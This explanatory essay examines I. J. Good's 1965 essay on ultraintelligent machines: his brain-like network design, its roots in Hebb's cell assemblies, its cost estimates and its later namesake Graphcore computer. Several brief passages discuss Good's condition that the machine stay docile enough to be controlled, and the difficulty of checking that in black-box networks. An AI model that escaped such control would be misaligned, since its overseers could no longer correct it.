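# The machine I. J. Good described in his 1965 essay on ultraintelligence

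## What is Good's 1965 essay, and why does its machine design matter?

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is a 58-page essay by the British statistician I. J. Good, dated 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

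Most people who know the essay know it for that paragraph, but Good spends most of the essay on a theory of how the brain stores and recalls ideas, and on a proposal to build a machine on similar lines.

### The author and the text

Irving John Good (1916–2009), known as Jack, received a doctorate in mathematics from Cambridge in 1941 and that May joined Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. He was the main statistician there under Alan Turing, and later under Hugh Alexander and Max Newman, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. After the war he worked with Newman on early computers at Manchester, then spent eleven years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. While at GCHQ, he developed Bayesian statistics in his spare time, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009). In this approach, probabilities express degrees of belief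 and new evidence revises them. It was unpopular at the time, but Good uses it throughout the essay, where he treats remembering a name as a problem of estimating probabilities.

Good moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and stayed for the rest of his career. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* suggests that the essay helped make him the obvious person for Stanley Kubrick to consult on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

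The essay grew out of two talks Good gave, one in October 1962 at a conference on "biocommunications" at the Neuropsychiatric Institute of the University of California, Los Angeles, and one in January 1963 at a meeting of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' society. The IEEE paper was titled "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence", which also describes the later essay's contents fairly accurately. Good finished a first draft of the essay in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964.

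It then appeared on pages 31 to 88 of volume 6 of Academic Press's series *Advances in Computers*. The volume's editors, Franz Alt and Morris Rubinoff, regarded the use of computers in areas close to human thinking as one of the most active frontiers of the field, according to a catalogue entry for *Advances in Computers* (1966). Virginia Tech's library holds a reprint with a 1965 copyright line, so the work often appears as Good (1965), though some sources list it as Good (1966). Good had a full draft by the spring of 1963, so neither year is a reliable guide to when he formed his views.

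The table of contents shows roughly where Good put his effort. The page counts below are approximate because a section can begin partway down a page.

| Section | First page | Pages (about) | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2 | Introduction |
| 2 | 33 | 4 | Ultraintelligent machines and their value |
| 3 | 37 | 3 | How a receiver restores a noisy signal |
| 4 | 40 | 3 | Ways to represent meaning |
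| 5 | 43 | 11 | Human recall compared with searching a library |
| 6 | 54 | 20 | Cell assemblies and subassemblies |
| 7 | 74 | 3 | Meaning in terms of assemblies |
| 8 | 77 | 1 | Why meaning saves storage |
| 9 | 78 | 2 | Conclusions |
| 10 | 80 | 3 | Mathematical appendix |
| 11 | 83 | 6 | References |

A cell assembly, the subject of the longest section, is the psychologist Donald Hebb's term for a large group of nerve cells that become active together and represent one idea. The sections on recall and cell assemblies take up 31 of the essay's 49 pages, not counting the appendix and references. Good discusses the intelligence explosion in a few paragraphs. Even the four pages of section 2 are mostly about other topics, including the machine's price, chess programs and a scheme for connecting the machine's parts by radio.

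Good wrote much more about the machine than about the intelligence explosion, but he took the explosion seriously. He put it near the front of the essay, came back to it in his conclusions, and opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the famous paragraph nearly always leave out that opening sentence and the condition that the machine be docile.

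### Neurons, networks and programs

Understanding Good's description of the machine requires a little biology. A neuron, or nerve cell, takes in signals through branching input fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal out along another fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction where an output branch of one neuron meets an input branch of the next. The signals are electrical pulses of about 100 millivolts, each lasting about a millisecond, as Kurzweil explains in *Another Formula for Intelligence*.

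A neuron sends out a pulse, or "fires", when the input reaching it within a short interval adds up to a certain level, called its firing threshold. Some synapses are stronger than others, so the same incoming pulse can have a large or small effect. Excitatory synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely.

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units with connections of this sort between them. Each connection has a number attached, its weight, which does the job of a synapse's strength. In the simplest version every input x is either 1 (active) or 0 (inactive), and a unit with threshold θ fires when

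w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

where the w's are the weights. Take a unit with a threshold of 1 and three inputs, weighted 0.6, 0.5 and −0.8. If the first two inputs are active, the sum is 1.1 and the unit fires. If the third joins them, the sum drops to 0.3 and the unit stays silent, so the third connection works like an inhibitory synapse.

Suppose the unit should not have fired when only the first two inputs were active. A trainer can correct it without writing a new rule, by applying a fixed procedure that lowers the weight of each active connection by 0.1. The sum falls to 0.9, so the unit no longer fires. Training a network means repeating such corrections across many units and examples until the network behaves as the trainer wants. Good meant something similar by reinforcement, the strengthening or weakening of connections through reward or punishment.

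To write a program, a programmer must first figure out how to do the task and then spell out the steps in code. In a report for IBM, Good (1959) observed that most work on artificial intelligence so far had taken this route, with programs for chess, for checkers, and for proving theorems in logic and geometry. He suggested that it might instead be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, though he granted that imitating intelligence seems to require an accurate understanding of what intelligence is. This possibility is a large part of the appeal of neural networks for anyone who wants to build an intelligent machine without a theory of intelligence, which nobody had in 1959.

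The split between the two approaches lasted for decades. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert tells the early history as a fairy tale about two sisters, one who built models of intelligence from idealised neurons and one who built them from computer programs. Finkbeiner (1988) still describes two camps, one programming computers with rules of logical reasoning and the other imitating the brain's wiring.

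However, an ordinary computer can run a program that simulates a neural network. According to Barrat, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns, ran on a room-sized IBM machine. The distinction between a network and a program is therefore more useful for describing where a machine's ability comes from than for describing its hardware. A traditional chess program picks its moves by rules written in its code, whereas the code of a simulated network contains only the procedures for adding up signals and adjusting weights. Whatever the network has learned is in the weights, which no programmer chose.

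Good leaned toward neural networks. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he expected its instruction to resemble that of a child. Barrat quotes him as saying, about his evaluation of the Perceptron for IBM, that he had thought neural networks "as likely as programming" to lead to an intelligent machine. In the essay, he considers them more likely than programming to do so.

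### Two pictures of the same explosion

A seed AI is a comparatively small initial program meant to reach superhuman ability by repeatedly improving its own code. The idea came after Good's 1965 essay and appears in writing on the dangers of superhuman AI from about 2000 onwards.

Readers often encounter Good's famous paragraph alongside the idea of a program that rewrites itself and gets smarter with each pass. In Barrat's paraphrase, the first machine sets off the explosion "as it repeatedly self-improved, or simply made smarter machines". The second half of that phrase is closer to Good's paragraph, in which machines design other machines. By contrast, Graphcore, a chip maker with a commercial interest in neural networks, credits Good with setting out the need for complex neural networks as the way to build intelligent machines.

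Both readings are possible because Good's paragraph relies on a single premise about the machine, that it can do anything intellectual, including designing machines, better than a person can. His argument there doesn't depend on what the machine is made of or how it was built, so the paragraph alone could describe a self-rewriting program, a trained network, or something else. The evidence for what Good had in mind is in the rest of the essay.

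The machine's design matters partly for historical accuracy. If Good was describing a brain-like network that a teacher instructs, his essay is weak evidence that people in the 1960s already imagined seed AI, even though his machine and seed AI are often mentioned together.

The machine's design also matters for control. Good made the happy outcome depend on the machine being docile, and how one might check for docility surely depends on the kind of machine. People can at least read the text of a hand-written program, though a long one can be too hard to follow. A trained network has no such text for its learned behaviour, which is why Barrat classes neural networks as "black box" systems, meaning that people can understand their inputs and outputs but not the steps in between.

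### How much of a design is it?

Good's 1965 essay gives less detail about the machine's design than an engineer would want. He warned in his introduction that he would suggest no blueprint and would not refer to transistors, diodes or cryogenics (the use of very cold components), though he then recommended cryogenics for its low power consumption. He wrote that the machine would not be on the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have ...", and his essay is an example of talking big. One of his aims was to pinpoint the difficulties.

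Good didn't apologise for speculating. He expected designers to arrive at an ultraintelligent machine by successive approximation, through rounds of speculation, theory and experiment, and he thought the share of speculation had to be highest at the start. He described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions, and put the word "conclusions" in quotation marks.

Some of the gaps in Good's design are large. Nobody knew what numerical settings a neural net would need to behave intelligently, so the designer would have to guess which features of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, were worth copying and which were there only for biochemical reasons. Good's theory also requires that one network can hold a very large number of distinct cell assemblies. He called for theorems to show that it can, but had none to offer. He said many other decisions would have to be made before anyone could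 run a really useful experiment.

Good describes the machine's components and a way of connecting them. He also proposes a rule by which the connections change with use, and a way of teaching the machine. He gives reasons for these choices, usually cost or what the brain seems to do. Here, "design" means a sketch supported by reasons. Nobody could build the machine from it, but it is specific enough to show what kind of machine he had in mind.

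Good conceded that his main claim, that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast neural network, might be wrong. In that case, he hoped his theory would still contribute to psychology.

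## Where did Good's ideas about brain-like machines come from?

Good was a statistician, and he took most of his brain theory from psychologists and physiologists. Its core is Hebb's account of how nerve cells organise themselves into groups. Good discussed this account in a 1958 lecture at IBM on brain-like machines. By then a team had tested it on a computer, and one of Hebb's students had found a serious flaw in it.

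### Hebb's theory

In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb (1949) wanted to explain how thought can continue without sensory input fully controlling it. Some psychologists compared the cortex to a telephone exchange, in which learning connects cells on the sensory side to cells that control the muscles. Others treated the cortex as a uniform medium in which only the overall pattern of excitation counted. Hebb objected that in both accounts signals seemed to pass promptly from the senses to the muscles, which left no room for the delay between stimulus and response that is typical of thought.

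Hebb's own theory starts with single cells. When cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, some growth or chemical change makes A better at firing B. Hebb guessed that the points where the cells touch get bigger, though his argument didn't depend on this. He admitted that others had made much the same assumption before, and that critics had repeatedly found it unsatisfactory.

Suppose, for illustration, that a cell has a firing threshold of 1 and two inputs, weighted 0.6 and 0.5. Neither input can fire the cell alone, but together they add up to 1.1 and it fires. Under Hebb's rule, each weight then grows, say by 0.1. After four firings the first weight has reached 1.0, so the first input can fire the cell alone. The cell now responds to part of a pattern as it used to respond to the whole. Unlike learning by reward and punishment, Hebb's rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether the cell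 was right to fire.

In Hebb's theory, when an animal looks at the same thing many times, each look fires roughly the same scattered cells in the areas beyond the visual cortex. Some of these cells happen to connect with one another, and those connections get stronger until some of them form closed loops. Hebb called the result a cell assembly and compared it to a three-dimensional lattice with no regular structure. He realised that it looked suspicious to have connections exactly where his theory needed them. In reply, he cited an estimate of 1,300 contacts on a single nerve cell and argued that among so many randomly arranged fibres, even an improbable connection must turn up often.

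Once the links are strong enough, activity can keep circulating in the assembly after the stimulus has gone. In a single short loop it would die out within about a hundredth of a second, partly because a cell that has just fired needs time to recover. A lattice offers other routes while the cell recovers, so Hebb thought the activity might often last half a second or a second. He chose that figure to match psychologists' estimates of how long a single item holds a person's attention. The circulating activity also preserves a new memory until the slower physical growth is complete and the memory no longer depends on the activity.

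A train of thought is then a chain of assemblies, each helping to set off the next. Hebb called such a chain a phase sequence.

### Memories spread over many cells

A cell assembly has spare routes, so Hebb expected it to survive the loss of some of its cells. This fits the conclusions of Karl Lashley, a psychologist who had searched for the engram, the physical trace of a memory. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the printed version of the IBM lecture, Good (1959) quotes the physiologist John Eccles's summary of Lashley's argument. According to Eccles, Lashley argued convincingly that any act of recall involves millions of neurons, that the brain holds each memory in multiple forms, and that each neuron, or even each synapse, takes part in many memories.

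Good added that surgeons can remove part of a person's cortex with little noticeable effect, although the operation tends to reduce general intelligence. If each idea depended on its own neuron, cutting a single neuron would often have a large effect on behaviour, which he thought very unlikely. He also thought that a brain would use its cells more efficiently if it used a reasonable proportion of them at once, in different combinations, than if it had one neuron per concept. He compared this to superimposed coding, a method of indexing documents that he used again in the 1965 essay.

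### Testing and repairing the theory

Hebb's theory was detailed enough to simulate. In *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956) simulated it on an IBM 704 computer, including some ideas from Hebb's student Peter Milner. They started with an unorganised network of simulated neurons and found that cell assemblies formed in it. Assemblies also gained and lost members, as Hebb had expected, and the team found a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. However, the assemblies didn't yet behave just as the theory required, and the team thought that changes to the theory and the simulation might help. The simulation gives some support to the claim that groups of neurons can form without anyone designing them, but it's much weaker evidence that such groups can function as ideas.

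Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, identified a basic problem with Hebb's network by comparing it to a nuclear reactor. A reactor runs steadily when each splitting atom causes, on average, one more to split, and activity in the network stays level when each firing neuron makes one other fire on average. Extra neutrons in a reactor slightly reduce that average, which corrects small errors, but extra activity in Hebb's network increases it, because a neuron adds up its inputs and fires more easily when many arrive together. A slight rise therefore grows until every cell is firing as fast as it can. Milner concluded that the network had only two stable states, "full on" and "full off". Neither is useful for thinking, because an assembly can represent one idea only if most cells outside it stay quiet.

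The network lacked inhibition. Hebb had left it out when many physiologists strongly opposed the idea, but by 1957 they generally accepted it. Milner proposed that each excitatory cell, when it fires, also sets off nearby cells that inhibit its neighbours. Suppose each cell could fire ten others without inhibition. Activity would multiply by ten at each step, and inhibition would grow with it until only one impulse in ten fired a cell. Each active cell would then fire one other on average, so activity would level off. If activity rose further, fewer impulses would succeed and it would fall back, and if it dropped too low, more would succeed and it would recover.

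Milner also assumed that a firing cell mostly escapes the inhibition it causes, so activity keeps returning to the same assembly of cells. When that assembly tires, another takes over. Which one comes next depends partly on what he called priming. An impulse that fails to fire a cell still makes it easier to fire for many seconds, so an assembly that several recent thoughts have primed is more likely to become active.

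This repair was only theoretical. Milner acknowledged that greater activity would also make cells easier to fire, which would offset the inhibition by an unknown amount, and he could only assume that the quantities worked out. He thought such a model was mainly useful for showing that one could design a machine that would "want" or "avoid" chosen stimuli and learn what to do about them. He treated whether real brains worked the same way as a separate question. Good found the idea of groups inhibiting one another very reasonable when he discussed it at IBM, though in 1965 he added a central regulator of his own.

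Biologists have had trouble confirming Hebb's theory. Buzsaki (2010), in *Neural Syntax*, writes that identifying cell assemblies in experiments "has proven notoriously difficult". This is a bigger problem for the theory as psychology than as a plan for a machine, since an engineer could build assemblies whether or not the brain has them. But Good was confident in the design partly because he believed the brain already worked that way, so this difficulty weakens his case somewhat.

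### The IBM lecture

Good gave his lecture on 17 December 1958 at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and IBM issued it in June 1959. The lecture begins with the choice between copying the brain and analysing intelligent behaviour to program it.

Good took the brain seriously partly because people can't explain much of what they do. Logic is conscious, so a programmer can examine the steps and write them down, but a person can recognise a man's face without being able to draw it. Good thought the difficulty of designing automata lay in "expressing in conscious terms what is unconscious". A network that learned to recognise faces for itself would avoid this difficulty, at least in principle.

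Good didn't know how much of the brain a designer should copy, and called this the "64-million dollar question". He listed fifteen candidate features, including the vast number of neurons, the inhibitory connections, the extent to which the brain works in parallel, and the fact that people can become mentally ill.

Good defended randomness at greater length than any other feature. He argued that identical twins have the same genes but different fingerprints, and the cortex is far more complicated than a fingerprint, so chance must determine much of its fine wiring at birth. He called this randomness "partial and local" because the cortex also has specialised areas, layers and at least seven types of neuron.

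Good also had an engineering argument for random connections. A large enough random network will contain every smaller network that anyone will ever need, whereas a designer who plans each connection may accidentally leave out a useful one. Connecting every unit to every other would also avoid that danger, but a random network offers more variety for the same money spent on connections. As Good put it, "Planning removes freedom". He added that randomness might solve some design problems by evading them.

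I think that last remark shows the weakness of the argument. A random network may well contain the right circuit, but something still has to find and strengthen that circuit, so much of the difficulty moves from design to learning.

The idea of starting from random wiring came from others. Good wrote that it had been around for about twelve years, and cited W. Ross Ashby, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. In 1948, Turing had also proposed training largely random networks of neuron-like units.

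### Good's verdict on the perceptron

The best-known machine of this kind was the perceptron. In the version Rosenblatt (1958) described, a mosaic of sensory points has random connections to a layer of association units. One set of these units favours the answer 1 and another set favours 0, and the set with the stronger total signal wins. A unit gains strength whenever it is active, and units in the winning set gain it faster. To teach the machine to tell squares from circles, an experimenter shows it many squares while forcing the answer 1, and many circles while forcing the answer 0. A new square then tends to activate units that earlier squares have strengthened.

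Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units in each set, after training on 100 squares and 100 circles, would have a 92% chance of classifying a familiar shape correctly and an 85% chance with a new one. He wrote that simulations had confirmed all his main predictions. He acknowledged that without a trainer this kind of perceptron ended up giving the same answer to everything, but he claimed to have a proof that a small change, making the units' strengths decay over time, would let it form meaningful concepts with no human help.

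Good was sceptical. He had heard second-hand that, at a symposium that November, Rosenblatt had said his new mathematics replaced his earlier work and was also incorrect. Since Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, Good saw no point in quoting them. He also could not find a proper report of the experiments. A perceptron could apparently tell shapes on the left of its field from shapes on the right, and there was "a rumour" that it could distinguish squares from circles. Good suggested that, after enough examples, a new square may cover much the same area as one the machine has already seen, so the machine could recognise it without grasping what a square is.

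Good's list of Rosenblatt's main contributions began with choosing a good name for the idea and getting it a lot of publicity, which helped to bring in a $100,000 grant. He did approve of the attempt to prove theorems about large groups of artificial neurons, because relying on simulation alone could require a huge number of experiments. He also supported the work on programming logic, geometry and chess.

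### Combining a network with a computer

In the lecture, Good guessed that efficient intelligent machines would combine the two approaches in a "symbiosis" of a general-purpose computer and partly random networks. The computer would handle the parts of thinking that people had analysed completely, and the network would handle the rest, roughly matching the division between the conscious and unconscious mind. Rosenblatt had already suggested that coupling a perceptron to a digital computer might overcome the remaining problems of grammar and syntax in automatic translation. Good quoted a slightly later report by Rosenblatt with nearly the same title, so he may have found the idea there, though he applied it to thinking in general.

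Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1988. He assumed that someone would succeed within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

Good's 1962 paper *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* gave a more specific reason to think programming techniques alone might not be enough. Good wanted people to be able to program a computer in ordinary typed language. He thought this would become possible only if nearly perfect machine translation did too, which would require a deep analysis of meaning and of the logic of analogy. Existing programming languages could barely deal with analogy, so he thought the machine might also need a structure something like the brain's, including networks that were random or at least looked random.

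Good suggested that reward and punishment, which some programs already used, might work much better on a structure of this kind. The training would resemble a baby's, with demonstrations first, then conversation, and reinforcement throughout. He again proposed adding the features of an ordinary computer, and thought the combination "might well be the solution".

In the same essay, Good still expected work on artificial intelligence to expand exponentially over the next eight years or so, largely because programming techniques were improving. He left open whether the next big step would be a program or a brain-like machine. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were in human form. Good inferred that the main problem was to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to a baby's would mostly be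 a matter of expense.

In an endnote, Good passed on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks had too few components. Poor results from a small perceptron therefore don't rule out Good's hopes for vast networks, though success with a small one wouldn't show that a vast network would work.

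## What hardware did Good propose, how much of it, and at what cost?

By 1962 Good hoped to join a brain-like network to an ordinary computer. In the 1965 essay he estimated how large the network might have to be, suggested a way to connect its parts, and compared its price with what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth.

### The case for parallel working

Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980. A nerve pulse lasts about a millisecond, so a neuron can send at most about a thousand per second. The computer would therefore be about a million times faster. But a conventional computer does most of its work one step at a time, while the human cortex has about five billion neurons that can all work at once. Each neuron has 20 to 80 dendrites and thousands of synapses.

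Good didn't write out a comparison between the cortex and the computer, but his figures allow one. If every neuron fired at top speed, the cortex would produce five trillion pulses a second, 5,000 times as many as the computer. A simulation would also have to work out the effect of each pulse at perhaps a thousand synapses, which raises the factor to five million. Most neurons are quiet at any given moment, but even if only a thirtieth are active (Good's rough guess for the share that represents a single word), the factor is still over 100,000. Good thought it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent machine would need to be ultraparallel, his word for a machine in which a vast number of components work at the same time.

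Good admitted it was "just possible" that ultraparallel working would prove unnecessary. The brain relies on redundancy, doing more than the minimum so that it still works when some of its unreliable neurons fail or die. A machine with reliable parts might get the same results from far fewer operations. But Good considered it very wasteful for only a small proportion of a machine's components to be active at once.

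That reply concerns economy and doesn't show that a serial machine would fail. If idle parts are cheap enough, the waste hardly matters. Still, Good didn't mention the doubt in his conclusions, where he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine "will need to be ultraparallel".

Good estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already store that many. The difficulty was finding the right one quickly. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, and Good thought it hardly practical for a conventional machine to keep the strength of association for every pair immediately accessible. The machine would instead have to list each word's associates and compare the lists for all the words it had just received, which is slow.

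If each word had its own artificial neuron, with a fibre to every other neuron, the machine would need almost 900 million fibres, and most of it would be idle most of the time. Good preferred a network in which each neuron helps to store many words. He thought a conventional computer that could compare lists very fast might be good enough for looking up documents by index terms.

### Connecting the parts by radio

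A network on the scale of the cortex would need trillions of connections. Good suggested making them by radio. Many of the machine's components would contain a tiny transmitter and receiver, with a range much shorter than the machine. Two nearby artificial neurons would be connected if one transmitted on or near the frequency the other received. Closer tuning would make the connection stronger. Each receiver would need numerous filters, circuits that let through only a narrow band of frequencies, to pick up signals from many neighbours.

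Suppose neuron A transmits at 100 megahertz and neuron B has a filter set to 103. Little of A's signal gets through, so the connection is weak. If the machine is then rewarded for something A and B did together, the filter might shift to 102, and B would receive more of A's signal next time. Good said that positive reinforcement would correspond to improved tuning. The network could therefore learn without anyone rewiring it. The short range would also let neurons in distant parts of the machine use the same frequency without interfering with each other, though Good didn't mention this advantage.

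The proposal takes up only a paragraph of the essay. Good didn't say how many frequencies would be available, how a filter would retune itself, or how much power billions of transmitters would use. He also didn't explain how one neuron would inhibit another, though a receiver could presumably subtract the signals from certain filters. Distance looks like a harder problem, because short-range radio links only neighbours and Good's theory of thought requires groups of neurons that extend across much of the network. Distant neurons would have to pass signals through many others or use some other kind of connection.

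Good offered radio only as something that "might be useful". The rest of the design would work with any connection whose strength can change.

### The rest of the installation

As in his 1959 proposal, Good wanted an ordinary electronic computer to handle the formal operations. For example, it might speed up probability calculations during recall, so that the machine could consider more complicated relationships among clues than a person does.

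The machine would also control a large but comparatively slow information-retrieval system costing several million dollars. Computers of the time already had several levels of storage, each larger and slower than the last, because a very large store with instant recall was too expensive. Good thought the machine might as well have both the computer and the retrieval system, since they would add little to the total cost.

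The machine could also keep detailed, accurately timed recordings of all its experiences, on photographic film or by other means. On Good's theory, brain-like memories gradually lose detail, and these recordings would make up for the loss. He wrote that they would allow perfect recall "without hypnotism", an advantage over almost everyone. For input and output he suggested a visual field, a sense of touch and artificial limbs.

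Good never settled on a size for the network. He suggested experimenting, after smaller trials, with a network 50 neurons thick and 10,000 by 10,000 across. That comes to five billion neurons, the number he gave for the human cortex. In his conclusions he guessed that a machine would need "millions of units" working in parallel to compete with the brain at recall.

### The price and the value

Good reckoned that, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, a hundred billion dollars might pay for simulating all the neurons of a brain, "and of a whole man". That sum would buy ten billion neurons. In his 1959 lecture, Good had said that the brain has ten billion neurons and the whole nervous system about a hundred billion, so on those figures the whole man would cost about ten times as much.

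Good valued an ultraintelligent machine using an estimate by C. F. Carter, who had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at no less than £100 billion. Good called this amount a keynes. He thought the machine might reasonably be valued at a million keynes, or a megakeynes, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he doubted that anyone would provide more than about a thousandth of a keynes, or a millikeynes, to build it.

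| Item | Sum | In keynes |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes's value to the world | £100 billion | 1 |
| Value of an ultraintelligent machine | £100,000 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| Likely funding | £100 million | 0.001 |
| Artificial neurons for a whole brain | $100 billion (about £36 billion at the 1965 exchange rate) | 0.36 |

Spending a millikeynes for a chance p of gaining a megakeynes breaks even when

p × 1,000,000 = 0.001

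so p is one in a billion. A web transcription of the essay prints the chance that would justify the spending as "108", with an editor's note to check the superscript. If Good wrote 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, he was asking for ten times the break-even chance.

A bigger problem than the calculation's exponent is that the sign of the machine's value is uncertain, as Good conceded, because the human race might become redundant. If a finished machine is as likely to be worth minus a megakeynes as plus a megakeynes, the expected benefit is zero, and no chance of success justifies spending anything. If the odds are 60 to 40 in favour of the good outcome, the break-even chance is still only five in a billion. So the case for building the machine depends almost entirely on whether it's more likely to help than to harm, and very little on its price.

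Good expected even a millikeynes to be hard to raise "without first building the machine". He hoped that by about 1980 people working very closely with computers would achieve enough to attract large grants. A millikeynes would buy about 28 million artificial neurons at ten dollars each, roughly half a percent of the number in the cortex.

The price might fall. In 1962 Good had based a high cost estimate on the number of neurons in the cortex, but added that he might have overestimated because electronic components would be about a million times faster. In 1959 he had imagined that a machine good enough to design a better one might cost $100 million, which a millikeynes would easily cover.

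Good also thought that going beyond human ability would be fairly cheap. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. In 1962 he had been more optimistic, expecting that a small percentage increase would be enough to get from an ordinary baby's latent intelligence to the baby Newton's.

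### Can money replace ingenuity?

Nobody knew how to design an ultraintelligent machine, but Good thought it reasonable to suppose that "money and complication can be traded for ingenuity in design". He suggested, for example, that a well-designed machine with 10⁹ (a billion) components might be taught to become ultraintelligent, and that a much more carelessly designed machine with 10,000 times as many, 10¹³ (ten trillion), might be equally good.

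It isn't clear what counts as a component. If it's an artificial neuron, the well-designed machine has a fifth as many neurons as the human cortex, and the careless one has as many as 2,000 cortices. If it's a single connection, the careless machine has about as many connections as one human cortex with 2,000 synapses per neuron, which makes the claim much less extravagant.

Good drew support from W. Ross Ashby, the author of *Design for a Brain*. As Good described Ashby's view in 1959, a machine's initial structure doesn't much matter as long as it has many units that communicate with one another. In 1965 Good wrote that his own theory "tempts one to believe" something similar. That theory explains thinking partly through small, tightly connected groups of neurons inside larger ones. He thought such groups would occur naturally in any large network that looks partly random, including human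 society. If so, a designer who builds a big enough network doesn't have to plan all of the necessary structure.

But a network can contain such groups without being intelligent. Making Hebb's original network 10,000 times larger, for example, wouldn't have made up for its lack of inhibition. Good gave this example immediately after the trade-off to show that some design is necessary. Extra components can therefore make up for inefficiency, but not for every kind of mistake, and Good couldn't tell in advance which mistakes would be fatal.

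He also gave no calculation or experiment to support the factor of 10,000. He introduced both numbers with the word "say", so they are best read as illustrations. He didn't discuss whether the larger machine would take longer to teach, though it would have far more connections to adjust.

In an endnote to his 1962 essay, Good considered whether a brain with too many neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation, just as a business or a country can be too large. This would explain why people aren't much more intelligent, but he thought other explanations were more acceptable. Perhaps neurons are already as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a larger head would make people top-heavy. A machine doesn't have this limit on its size, so if Good was right about people, he had some reason to expect more from a larger machine, though he had no evidence that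 one with ten trillion components would stay organised.

If each component cost ten dollars, Good's price for an artificial neuron, the careless machine would cost $100 trillion and the well-designed one $10 billion. To build the careless machine for a millikeynes, each component would have to cost less than three thousandths of a cent. Good expected great advances in miniaturisation by 1980, but he didn't predict a price.

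Good also warned that without better theory the amount of experimentation "might be prohibitive". This limits the trade-off, because a designer who uses less ingenuity will probably need more experiments to find a design that works.

### Graphcore's "Good computer"

In 2022 the British chip maker Graphcore announced a machine named after Good. Graphcore's co-founder Nigel Toon had praised Good's prediction of ultraparallel machines in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (2016), which he wrote for the centenary of Good's birth.

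Toon and Knowles (2022), in *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, promised to deliver the "Good computer" by 2024 for about $120 million. They said it would run at over 10 exaflops (ten billion billion arithmetic operations per second), have up to 4 petabytes of memory, and support AI models with 500 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers such as a network's weights). They put the brain's parameter count at more than 100 trillion.

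According to AIwire's *Graphcore Announces Wafer-on-Wafer IPU, 'Good' Computer* (2022), Graphcore's planned Good computer would contain 8,192 of the company's processors, from a generation not yet released. Graphcore intended to sell the computer to several customers. Its existing processors each had 1,472 independent cores. If the new ones had the same number, the computer would have about 12 million cores, which fits Good's guess of "millions of units" working in parallel.

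Simon Knowles, the other co-founder, told AIwire that a machine whose information capacity clearly exceeds the brain's could make ultraintelligent AI possible. This is close to Good's hope that size can make up for a lack of theory. But Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, so a machine could hold more parameters than a brain and still not meet his definition.

The machine wasn't ready in time. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, bought Graphcore in July 2024. Jon Peddie Research's *SoftBank buys Graphcore* cited unnamed sources who said the Good computer was "far from ready". Graphcore had lost $205 million before tax in 2022 on sales of $2.7 million, according to Alliance News' *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*. A single Good computer would have cost more than 40 times that year's sales.

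US export controls had also forced Graphcore out of China in 2023, as Data Center Dynamics' *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore* reported. The newsletter Turing Post puts much of the blame on the difficulty of competing with the software that Nvidia, the dominant AI chip maker, had built around its own chips. These problems are commercial, and they are little evidence of whether Good was right to want an ultraparallel machine. According to Peddie's *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank*, SoftBank put the Graphcore team to work on a different chip, Izanagi, after the sale.

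## How would the network form and hold a thought?

The longest section of the 1965 essay explains what billions of neurons might do once connected. Good discusses the brain and the machine together because he expected them to work similarly. He took the idea of the cell assembly from Hebb, along with the figure of about half a second for how long an assembly stays active, and he took inhibition from Milner. He added an emphasis on subassemblies, an estimate of how many neurons an idea occupies, and a central regulator to keep the network steady.

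### From one thought to the next

In this version of the theory, an assembly is many neurons that can all fire at least once within the same quarter to half a second. While active, it tends to inhibit the rest of the cortex. Some other neurons may still fire, but not enough for another assembly to become very active. So one assembly dominates for about half a second, and it usually stands for one item of conscious thought, such as a word or a familiar phrase.

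Then the assembly becomes fatigued and breaks up. Activity can keep circulating in its more densely connected parts, called subassemblies, after the whole has stopped. Good estimated that subassemblies typically last about ten seconds, with a range from one second to several minutes. A subassembly can also break up, leaving even smaller, denser groups that last longer. Many subassemblies can be active at once because none of them dominates the cortex. Good suggested that they correspond to unconscious thoughts, especially those just below awareness.

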